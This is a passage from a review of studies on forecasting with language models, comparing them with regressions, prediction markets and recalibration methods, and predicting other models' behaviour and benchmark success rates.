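| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Regression on the base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.148 | 15% |
| Base rate of the failure alone | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on solved cases | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| Inkling, without fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 | −10% |
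| Always 22% | 0.5 | 0.173 | 0% |

Seventeen leading language models forecast the same cases without the four signals. Their prompt contained 100 rows of the dataset, a definition of the failure with sample questions, a description of the target model with its starting rates, and the rule for what counts as an event. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and all of them ranked the cases worse than the failure's base rate did. In a smaller test with two of these models, showing them 200 or 350 rows instead of 100 did not help.

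GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression once it had the four signals, so the language models' main problem had been lacking the right cues. The 0.016 gap in AUROC is smaller than the standard error of the regression's AUROC, which is about 0.027 even if the 426 cases are treated as independent. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the regression combined the signals into a better ranking than the model did.

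GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast, even though its prompt gave the base rate for each failure. It would have scored about 0.153 by repeating the base rate. Its adjustments to the base rate improved the ranking from 0.713 to 0.785 but made the probabilities much worse. The language models on ForecastBench that could see the market price would also have scored better by copying it.

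Murphy's decomposition gives a rough idea of how far off the probabilities were. The regression's forecasts were close to calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points on average. If GPT-5.6 Sol separated events from non-events as well as the regression did, nearly all of the extra 0.072 in its Brier score was squared calibration error, and its probabilities were typically off by about 27 percentage points.

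GPT-5.6 Sol and the regression each had advantages in this comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol had more information about each case, because it received the original prompt as well as the four signals. But the regression had learned from thousands of outcomes, while the language model was given no solved cases and nobody corrected its probabilities afterwards. The regression had also learned indirectly where the threshold for an event usually lies. The language model was given the rule in words but not the threshold's value, which would have taken six harmless fine-tuning runs to calculate.

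A fairer test would have used the training cases to correct GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities, as Bigan and Dufour did for their language models. Chen and colleagues did not do this, so their Brier scores show the value of learning from outcomes more than any weakness in how GPT-5.6 Sol weighs cues.

In the regression, the two dataset scores together have about twice the weight of the base rate, but this difference matters little for ranking. The study did not include an equal-weight formula, but one would probably have ranked the cases about as well as the regression.

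#### More flexible formulas

When trained on the same cases, random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network did worse than the regression on the test cases, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 compared with 0.79. On a separate validation set they scored higher, reaching up to 0.95 against the regression's 0.92. That set contained new datasets but only the weaker AI models, so methods that fitted those models closely did well on it. A researcher who chose a method by its validation score would have picked one that extrapolated less well to stronger models.

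The regression's accuracy depends a good deal on which models and datasets are in the test. Across 200 random splits, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. These repeats didn't include any language models, so they don't show whether the regression's small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in ranking would hold on other splits.

#### What reading the dataset adds

Removing the two dataset scores lowers the regression's AUROC from 0.801 to 0.736 and worsens its Brier score from 0.134 to 0.148. Language models produced those scores by reading the data, so they contributed information to the forecast even though a formula made it. Einhorn's pathologists contributed in a similar way by rating individual features.

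A developer who wants to avoid one particular failure needs to know which of several datasets is most likely to cause it. The failure's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot rank them, and its AUROC for a single failure is exactly 0.5. Adding the starting rate raises this to 0.700, and adding the dataset scores raises it to about 0.79. By these figures, the starting rate accounts for a large part of the regression's ability to rank cases of a single failure, although Chen and colleagues credit all of it to the dataset scores.

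The scores add nothing to predictions of which failures a given dataset will cause. The base rate and starting rate reach 0.841 on that task without anyone reading the data. The researchers acknowledge that their formula mainly estimates how dangerous a dataset is and how common each failure is. It has little information about how a particular model will react, because only the starting rate differs between models.

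Language models also improved when they saw outcomes from related cases. The AUROCs of three language models rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when they were given a table showing how weaker models had changed after fine-tuning on the same dataset. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table. The four-signal regression still outperformed the language models without using these results. The study did not test a regression that included them as a cue. It tested only a majority vote of the weaker models, which did worse than the four-signal regression.

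Fine-tuning on 3,216 solved cases, more than the regression had, helped Inkling for a similar reason. Its Brier score went from worse than the constant's to slightly better. But Inkling had only the original prompt, not the four signals, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would combine the signals after learning from outcomes.

A second version of Inkling, fine-tuned on its own written reasoning, reached an AUROC of only 0.542. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a reasonably accurate forecast. Inkling rarely predicted events correctly, so only 12% of the training examples were events, about half the true rate. The poor result may come from that imbalance rather than from the reasoning.

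#### Multiple-choice answers and open conversation

Choosing a flattering answer from a list is only a proxy for flattering a real user. Chen and colleagues tested the connection indirectly by using their forecasts to find and remove suspicious rows from ordinary chat data. Models fine-tuned on the cleaned data chose fewer misaligned answers than models fine-tuned on all of it. But in 1,500 automated conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This is a weak test because the chat data contained little misbehaviour to remove, so it remains unclear whether the forecasts apply outside the multiple-choice questions. All the results come from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, far fewer than developers use to train a commercial model.

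### Predicting answers to new questions

An easier task is to predict how a model will answer a new question when its parameters stay the same. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with simple statistical methods on this task. Both predicted how two small open models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, would answer yes-or-no questions about situations such as a moral dilemma or a hiring decision. The researchers generated the questions from templates with five blanks, and some of the phrases that filled the blanks in the test were new.

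GPT-4 received the ten most similar solved questions from the same template, along with the target's probability of answering yes to each. The logistic regression could learn from all 500. Its inputs were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program produces to represent the meaning of a text.

The outcome is itself a probability, so the study measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the target says yes with probability y and the forecast is f, the error is

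y × ln(y / f) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y) / (1 − f))

The error is 0 for a perfect forecast and about 0.09 for a forecast of 60% when the true figure is 80%. The table shows average errors. Its last column is for an artificial target that the researchers built. This target computes its answers using a weighted sum of five numbers, one for each phrase.

| Forecaster | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna | Artificial target |
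|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Answer to the most similar question | 0.21 | 0.16 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, ten solved questions | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, also told the weights | – | – | 0.16 |

GPT-4's lead of 0.01 over the regression on the two real models is not good evidence that it was the better forecaster. Mills and colleagues used logistic regression to choose templates that were hard for simple methods, so the regression might well have been ahead on an ordinary selection of questions. On the other hand, GPT-4 had only ten solved questions to work from.

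On the artificial target, GPT-4 did worse than the average of past answers. Knowing how people and chatbots usually respond to a moral dilemma helps a language model predict Vicuna's answers, but it can mislead the model when the answers come from an arbitrary formula. Bigan and Dufour's language models similarly lost their advantage when the cues had no names. Telling GPT-4 the formula's weights cut its error by more than two-thirds, so it could apply a formula that it had failed to work out from ten examples.

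#### One number behind many answers

A very small statistical model can predict a language model's answers well from the language model's other answers about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. The language models had to estimate how likely an outcome was in some questions and make a decision in others, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at stated odds.

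Their statistical model assumes that one number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. It can be read as the language model's degree of belief. The probability that the language model says yes to decision j is

1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

with a separate a and b for each decision, learned from other cases. The size of b determines how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, which is worth accepting above a probability of 20%. Suppose a language model switches at exactly that point and z is 0.3. With b = 1 it accepts 63% of the time, and with b = 5 it accepts 94% of the time.

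Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, z, from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order (this measure generalises AUROC). Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

This study sets a high standard for any future comparison in which the forecasters can see some of a model's answers, because one hidden number and a logistic curve capture most of the pattern. It doesn't show which kind of forecaster is better, because no language model made forecasts in it.

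Some of a model's behaviour depends on chance, so a forecaster who sees only the case cannot predict it. The researchers had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and give several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. Using answers that followed the same reasoning generally improved the predictions, sometimes by a lot.

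### Predicting success rates

Language models can also forecast how capable another AI system will be. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed a language model the other agents' rates, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Their system is named after the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. In this test, however, the language model played five experts who each gave one estimate without revising it, and the researchers averaged the five estimates.

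GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true rate by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the mean of the other agents missed by 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points on the three benchmarks. The language models did much better, but the mean is a weak comparator because it uses no information about the hidden agent, including whether it runs on an old or a new model.

When one agent at a time is hidden from a single list, using the mean of the other agents' scores as the forecast always gives a correlation of exactly −1 with the truth, because hiding a strong agent lowers that mean and hiding a weak one raises it. On two of the benchmarks, the language models' estimates also had a negative correlation with the truth, though a much weaker one (−0.22 and −0.40), when the researchers concealed the agents' names and the description of the benchmark. When the models had both, the correlations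 were 0.97 and 0.92, and most of the improvement came from the names.

The language models contributed knowledge of how capable the named systems are. A regression given each system's score on another benchmark could use much of the same knowledge, but Lorenz and Fritz did not include one. Two of the three benchmarks appeared after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the models probably did not remember the hidden figures for those benchmarks.

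One benchmark, BountyBench, reports ten agents' results on three types of task: finding a software flaw, exploiting it and repairing it. Here an obvious formula needs no outside knowledge:

forecast = mean for the task type + (agent's mean on its other tasks − overall mean)

If agents repair 60% of flaws on average and this agent does 10 points better than average elsewhere, the forecast is 70%. The study tested the two means separately but not together. The mean for the task type alone had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual results, because some types are much easier than others. The language models' forecasts had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 overall but only about 0.71 within a task type, so much of their high overall correlation also came from these differences in difficulty.

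The estimates' uncertainty ranges were less reliable. The ranges that the imaginary experts considered plausible contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, the largest miss came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown. A forecast of a new, stronger system would face the same situation.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider

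A model might have information about its own behaviour that an outside forecaster could not get from the same description. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking each of the five target models to forecast the effect of its own fine-tuning. These forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than random ranking and lower than the scores of all 17 leading models.

This result doesn't rule out self-knowledge. The five targets are weaker than the outside forecasters, so they may be worse at forecasting in general. Pooling their forecasts may also have lowered the score, because if one model habitually gives high probabilities and another gives low ones, a combined ranking mixes these habits with their judgments of each case. A clean test would have each target forecast both itself and the other four, and check whether it does relatively better on itself.

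In *Looking inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and fine-tuned a second model on the first one's actual answers. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the second could not get from those answers. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Predicting how its own parameters will change after 1,000 new examples is much harder for a model than predicting its next answer.

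A model's plain statements are often informative about its current answers. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a fitted formula predicted a model's decisions from the probability the model stated for an event. For a highly capable model, that probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the model's other answers about the case. For weak models, the stated probability predicted decisions much less well.

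Results for explanations are more mixed. When Mills and colleagues added the target models' own explanations to the ten solved questions, GPT-4's predictions did not improve on average. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found clear gains in a different setup. Human participants and language models saw a model's answer to a question such as "Do all birds fly?" and predicted its answer to a variant such as "Do some birds fly?". Access to the model's explanation raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two language models making predictions and by about 15 for the stronger one. The explanations may have helped more in this study because the follow-up questions were much closer to the explained ones than in ALMANACS.

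These gains probably overstate how much the explanations taught about the model. Without an explanation, the weaker forecaster was right on 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions, where tossing a coin would get 50%. The forecasters could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often rather than more accurately. Comparing the forecasters with a simple rule would help to settle this. One such rule is to always predict that the model will repeat its first answer, which is equivalent to a persistence forecast.

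## What a language model adds to a forecast that already exists

People who could use a language model's forecast often already have another one, such as a market price, a risk score or the output of a regression. The language model's forecast should replace the existing one only if it is more accurate. A less accurate forecast may still improve the existing one when the two are combined, because a weaker forecaster can be right in some cases where a better one is wrong.

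In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) distinguish two measures of what a language model adds to an existing forecast. Replacement advantage is the reduction in error from using the language model's forecast instead of the existing one. Combination value is the largest reduction in error possible from moving the existing forecast towards or away from the language model's.

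### The best mix of two forecasts

Let e be the existing forecast's error, the forecast minus the outcome. Let d be the disagreement, the language model's forecast minus the existing one. Moving the existing forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the language model's changes the error from e to e + λd. With E for the average over all cases, the mean squared error becomes

E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

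This is lowest at

λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

and the reduction in error at that point, the combination value, is

E[de]² / E[d²]

However much a language model's forecast differs from the existing one, it is useful only if its probabilities are lower where the existing forecast is too high and higher where it is too low.

Suppose the existing forecast has a mean squared error of 0.16 and the language model 0.20, and that the product of their two errors averages 0.10. The language model's error is e + d, so

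E[de] = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06

E[d²] = 0.16 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.16

The best weight is 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375 and the gain is 0.0036 / 0.16 = 0.0225. The mixed error is 0.1375, lower than either forecaster's error alone. The table shows the results when the two forecasters' errors are more alike.

| Mean product of the errors | Best weight on the language model | Error of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.1375 |
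| 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.17 | −0.5 | 0.155 |

In the second row, the language model's forecast has the same errors as the existing forecast, plus unrelated errors of its own, so it adds nothing. In the third row, its errors are larger versions of the existing forecast's errors, and the best combination gives it a negative weight.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. Missing the best weight by δ raises the error by δ² × E[d²]. For the two forecasts in the first row, a plain average has an error of 0.14, and any weight between 0 and 0.75 gives a lower error than the existing forecast alone.

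Combining a language model's forecast with an existing one can improve the score even if the language model adds no information about the cases. Suppose an existing forecast gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time and 10% to events that happen 30% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.25. Averaging it with a constant forecast of 50% turns the probabilities into 70% and 30% and improves the score to 0.21, only because it corrects the existing forecast's overconfidence. A fair test therefore has to recalibrate the existing forecast before adding the language model's.

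### Pooling on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues studied 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had forecasts from prediction markets, crowds of forecasters or time-series formulas. Four open language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, forecast the same events from the wording of the question, the date and the rules for deciding the answer. The models could not search or see the existing forecasts.

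For each source, the researchers fitted weights for the five forecasts using past questions with known outcomes. Where a source had few past questions, they moved its weights towards those fitted to all sources together. They then recalibrated the combined forecast.

The best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts at 0.0757. Even the best mix of the four language models scored 0.0873. But adding the language models to the existing forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%, with an uncertainty range of 1.8% to 4.9%. Most of this improvement remained when the researchers recalibrated the existing forecasts with a more flexible method, which scored 0.0756 without the language models.

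The gain varied with the source of the existing forecast.

| Existing forecast | Questions | Brier score before | After pooling | Clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | No |
| Manifold prices | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | Yes |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | Yes |
| Crowd forecasts from the site INFER | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | Yes |
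| Formulas, US economic statistics | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | Yes |
| Formulas, armed conflict | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 | No |
| Formulas, Wikipedia statistics | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.1365 | No |
| Formulas, weather | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.1500 | No |
| Formulas, share prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | No |

The last five rows cover 520 questions for which the existing forecast was an average of simple statistical methods, including persistence, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Pooling improved the combined Brier score on these questions by 2.7%, from 0.17374 to 0.16909. About 70% of that gain came from the economic statistics. The language models added almost nothing for weather and share prices, which is unsurprising because they could not look anything up.

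The simple average also did slightly better than Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, three neural networks trained on large collections of time series, which scored between 0.1758 and 0.1765. The study did not test adding one of these networks to the average instead of the language models. A second statistical forecast might have brought a similar gain, so the 2.7% may not be specific to language models.

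The language models improved market and crowd forecasts most when few people had taken part. In the quarter of questions with the least participation relative to others from the same source, the language models together received a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A large crowd's forecast probably already reflects most of the information a language model has, although the study did not vary crowd size to test this.

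A later test was inconclusive. On 1,173 new questions from 26 February 2026 onwards, pooling improved the Brier score by 0.0023, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.0004 to a gain of 0.0049. Many questions were about the same events, so they formed 947 independent groups, and the researchers estimate that they needed about 1,800.

All four language models are old and mostly small by 2026 standards. Tiwari and colleagues also collected the forecasts after the events, relying on the models' training cutoffs to keep the outcomes out of the training data. Their results don't show how much a leading model with search would add.

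#### A system with search against liquid markets

*AIA Forecaster* gives some evidence on a stronger system, built by the investment company Bridgewater. Ten language model agents search the news separately, a supervisor looks into their disagreements, and a final step recalibrates the forecast. The test used 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, all with substantial trading. The system made one forecast for each market at each of five dates, 1,610 in total.

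The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the language model system 0.126. The best mix of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone. This gain agrees with the formula for the best mix. If λ is the system's weight and d is the difference between the two forecasts, the system's score exceeds the market's by E[d²] × (1 − 2λ). That gap is 0.015, so E[d²] must be about 0.045, and the predicted gain is λ² × 0.045, or about 0.005.

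Tiwari's models added almost nothing to Polymarket prices. Search may explain the difference from Bridgewater's results, though the two studies used different questions and language models. Leakage could produce the same pattern, because an article published after the forecast date would let a model correct the market's errors. Bridgewater's researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results contained later information. When they assumed no skill on the most suspicious ForecastBench cases, the Brier score worsened by less than 0.001, but they did not repeat this check on the 322 markets.

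On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system instead beat the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097 (lower is better). Mixing the two gave 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. With so few questions, errors in the estimated weight can worsen the score by more than mixing improves it. A version of the system that had seen the market price also got the same score, so the system's forecast may already have included any useful information in the price.

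### Showing the language model the existing forecast

A language model usually forecasts better when it sees the existing forecast. On the same 76 questions, adding the market price improved the score of Bridgewater's system with search from 0.085 to 0.075, where lower is better. It also improved a plain language model without search from 0.116 to 0.103. The price alone scored 0.096, so the plain model would still have done better by repeating it.

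Showing a language model the existing forecast can make it more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. When Tiwari and colleagues revealed the existing forecasts, the language models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but their combination value fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their probabilities and the existing forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The models had probably moved towards the forecasts they saw, which removed some useful disagreement along with some errors. If a formula will combine the two forecasts, it is therefore better to get the language model's forecast without showing it the existing one.

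The language model can instead make the final forecast itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested this against a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline repeats the market price on ForecastBench's market questions and gives the base rate for that kind of question on its dataset questions. Murphy's system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same price or base rate and could also search and download data.

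On 400 questions from late 2025, the baseline had a Brier Index (higher is better) of 81.5 on market questions and 58.3 on dataset questions. Murphy's system scored 2.3 points higher on market questions, which could be chance, and 4.5 points higher on dataset questions, which is unlikely to be chance. A time-series formula would have been harder to beat on dataset questions, because it would use recent values, which the system could look up but the base rate ignores. Three outside systems that had also seen the market prices did not significantly beat the baseline overall.

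Murphy's system writes a structured summary after each step, with its current probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. Without the summary, Gemini scored 78.9 on market questions, less than it would have scored by repeating the market price in its prompt. With the summary, it scored 84.2. GPT-5.4 scored 80.4 without the summary and slightly less with it. Murphy doesn't know why the summary helped only Gemini. Gemini's repeated forecasts of the same market question varied much less with the summary, which may have helped by reducing large, poorly supported moves away from the price.

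### Repairing a forecast with a formula

A language model's probabilities can be too extreme or too cautious, and a formula fitted to past outcomes can correct them. The best-known method, Platt scaling, is a logistic regression with a single cue, the log-odds of the original forecast p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)). Its weighted sum is therefore

s = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

A value of b above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value between 0 and 1 pulls them towards it. With a = 0 and b = 1.73, a forecast of 60% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 92%. Changing a raises or lowers all forecasts. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve.

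Neither method can reverse the order of two forecasts, so recalibration can correct the level of the probabilities but leaves the ranking almost unchanged. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, measured both effects on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, with corrections fitted to earlier questions. (Their version of Platt scaling uses p itself as the cue.)

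| Language model | Brier score before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression | AUROC before | AUROC after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.633 | 0.633 |

For most of the language models, the seemingly large improvements from recalibration came mainly from undoing the harm of departing from the base rate. Of the test questions, 83% ended in No, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141. All four models did worse than that before recalibration. Afterwards, Claude had a skill score of about 9%, and the others were close to zero.

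Dai and colleagues also developed a correction that can change the ranking. A small language model reads the question and the first model's forecast, then produces a range of plausible probabilities, whose mean is the corrected forecast. They trained it on outcomes and the spread of human forecasts for each question. The corrected Claude forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.742. Averaging three of Claude's answers had already raised the AUROC to 0.736, so the gain in ranking was small. When the small model saw only the question, its Brier score was 0.140, about the same as the constant, so nearly all the useful information had come from Claude's forecast.

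A correction fitted to one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3 32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Yes outcomes were probably more common there, so a correction fitted to questions that more often resolved No made the probabilities too low. The small language model transferred better, with a score of 0.228.

Even the direction of the correction varies. Dai and colleagues' models were overconfident, while Bridgewater's system was underconfident, perhaps partly because averaging ten disagreeing forecasts pulls the result towards the middle. *AIA Forecaster* reports that, on 498 ForecastBench questions, multiplying the log-odds by a fixed 1.73 improved the average forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). Fitting the correction to a different set of questions improved the score only to 0.1104. The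 superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, so the claim that the system matches them depends largely on this correction. The same correction also improves superforecasters' scores, though the system stayed ahead.

Newer models may need less recalibration. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro, while recalibrating Kimi K2.5 had gained about one point on the Brier Index in preliminary tests.

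### Whether reasoning adds information

Many forecasting systems have the language model reason in writing before it gives a probability. Without search, the model gains no new facts by reasoning, but it can use knowledge that a quick answer would leave unused, or calculate from the inputs, as GPT-4 Turbo did with company accounts. Questions about world events usually give a model much less to calculate with.

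Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. The models forecast 100 ForecastBench questions without search. The control prompt was a request for a probability only, and each other prompt added one instruction. The table shows the average change in Brier score; negative numbers are improvements.

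| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful changes were statistically significant in the main analysis. A simpler analysis, which ignored that the same questions and models recurred, also found significant gains from the two prompts about frequencies, but not from step-by-step reasoning. The models could still reason step by step under the control prompt, which may have narrowed the difference.

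The Bayesian prompt probably made the models' forecasts worse by pushing them further from 50%. The forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt, but the Bayesian prompt gave the models no extra information to justify the difference.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added o1 and o1-mini, two early models OpenAI trained to reason before answering. No prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and one written by superforecasters made them worse. Across all prompts, the average Brier score was 0.216 for o1 and 0.208 for GPT-4o. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, and later reasoning models may well gain more from it.

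Giving a language model other forecasters' reasoning did not by itself improve on averaging their forecasts. When Bridgewater's researchers gave a model ten forecasts with the reasoning behind them and asked for a final probability, its Brier score was 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 from a plain average of the probabilities. The model tended to give outlying opinions too much weight. A supervisor model that could run new searches to settle disagreements scored 0.1125, so the improvement probably came from the additional evidence.

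In a small test by Murphy, a language model's holistic reasoning did better than a formula applied to the same search results for 80 questions. For each result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The formula took the logarithm of the ratio between the two ratings, reduced it to allow for overlapping evidence, and added it to the log-odds of the starting forecast. The starting forecasts had a Brier Index of 63.1 (higher is better), the best version of the formula had 65.7, and the language model's own running judgment had 70.4.

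This result goes against the usual finding that judges should supply cues and a formula should combine them. But the formula was a weak example of that approach, because its inputs were a language model's rough ratings and only the single reduction factor was fitted to outcomes. A regression on the same ratings would have been a better test.

#### Why a good explanation is not enough

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any forecast. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs of the same system estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run's estimate started at 50%, fell to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail, and rose to 65% after it read about the president's executive order. In its last step, without any new search, the run noted that the site used fixed map images that take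 years to update, and lowered its estimate to 28%. The site did not display the name in time.

The point about fixed images could be a real broken-leg cue, and it came from reasoning about evidence already collected in that run. But the other four runs also produced explanations, and the five forecasts averaged 57%. One outcome can't show which explanations contain information, since the same argument would look like overthinking if the site had changed its maps in June.

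Tiwari and colleagues found that a language model's confidence did not predict the questions on which it would beat the existing forecast either. The AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.50 for the four models, no better than chance. A formula that was fitted to past results and used the models' earlier successes and failures reached 0.68. Reasoning can also raise a model's confidence without improving its forecast. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a rationale and then answered Yes or No, and the researchers took its forecast from the probability of each word. These forecasts ranked the questions as well as the probabilities the model stated, with an AUROC of 0.656, but they were so extreme that the Brier score worsened from 0.157 to 0.265.

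#### An experiment that would test it

A researcher could test whether reasoning adds information by giving one model the same questions and evidence with reasoning on and off. Each version should answer the same number of times, because averaging more answers improves accuracy even without reasoning. The researcher would recalibrate both versions on earlier questions and find the best mix of the existing forecast and the answers produced without reasoning. Reasoning has added information if including the answers produced with it improves that mix on new questions.

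To test whether a language model's written rationale is useful, researchers need to show a second forecaster either the probability alone or the probability with the rationale. In a third condition, the forecaster should see the same probability with an equally fluent argument written without access to the evidence. If the real rationale helps no more than this argument, the forecaster has gained nothing from its content.

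Dai and colleagues added the original model's rationale to the input of their small correcting model. The Brier score went from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude and from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama. The rationales therefore added almost no useful information beyond the probabilities, though the correcting model had only a billion parameters and may have been too weak to use them.

Such experiments need many questions, because the effects are small. The number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain is about

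(2.8 × s / gain)²

where s is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference in squared error. For step-by-step reasoning in the prompt study, s was 0.128 and the estimated gain 0.011, so a reliable test would take about 1,060 questions instead of 100. Pooled forecasts differ less from the existing ones, with an s of 0.038 in Tiwari and colleagues' data, but detecting a gain of 0.001 would still take more than 11,000.
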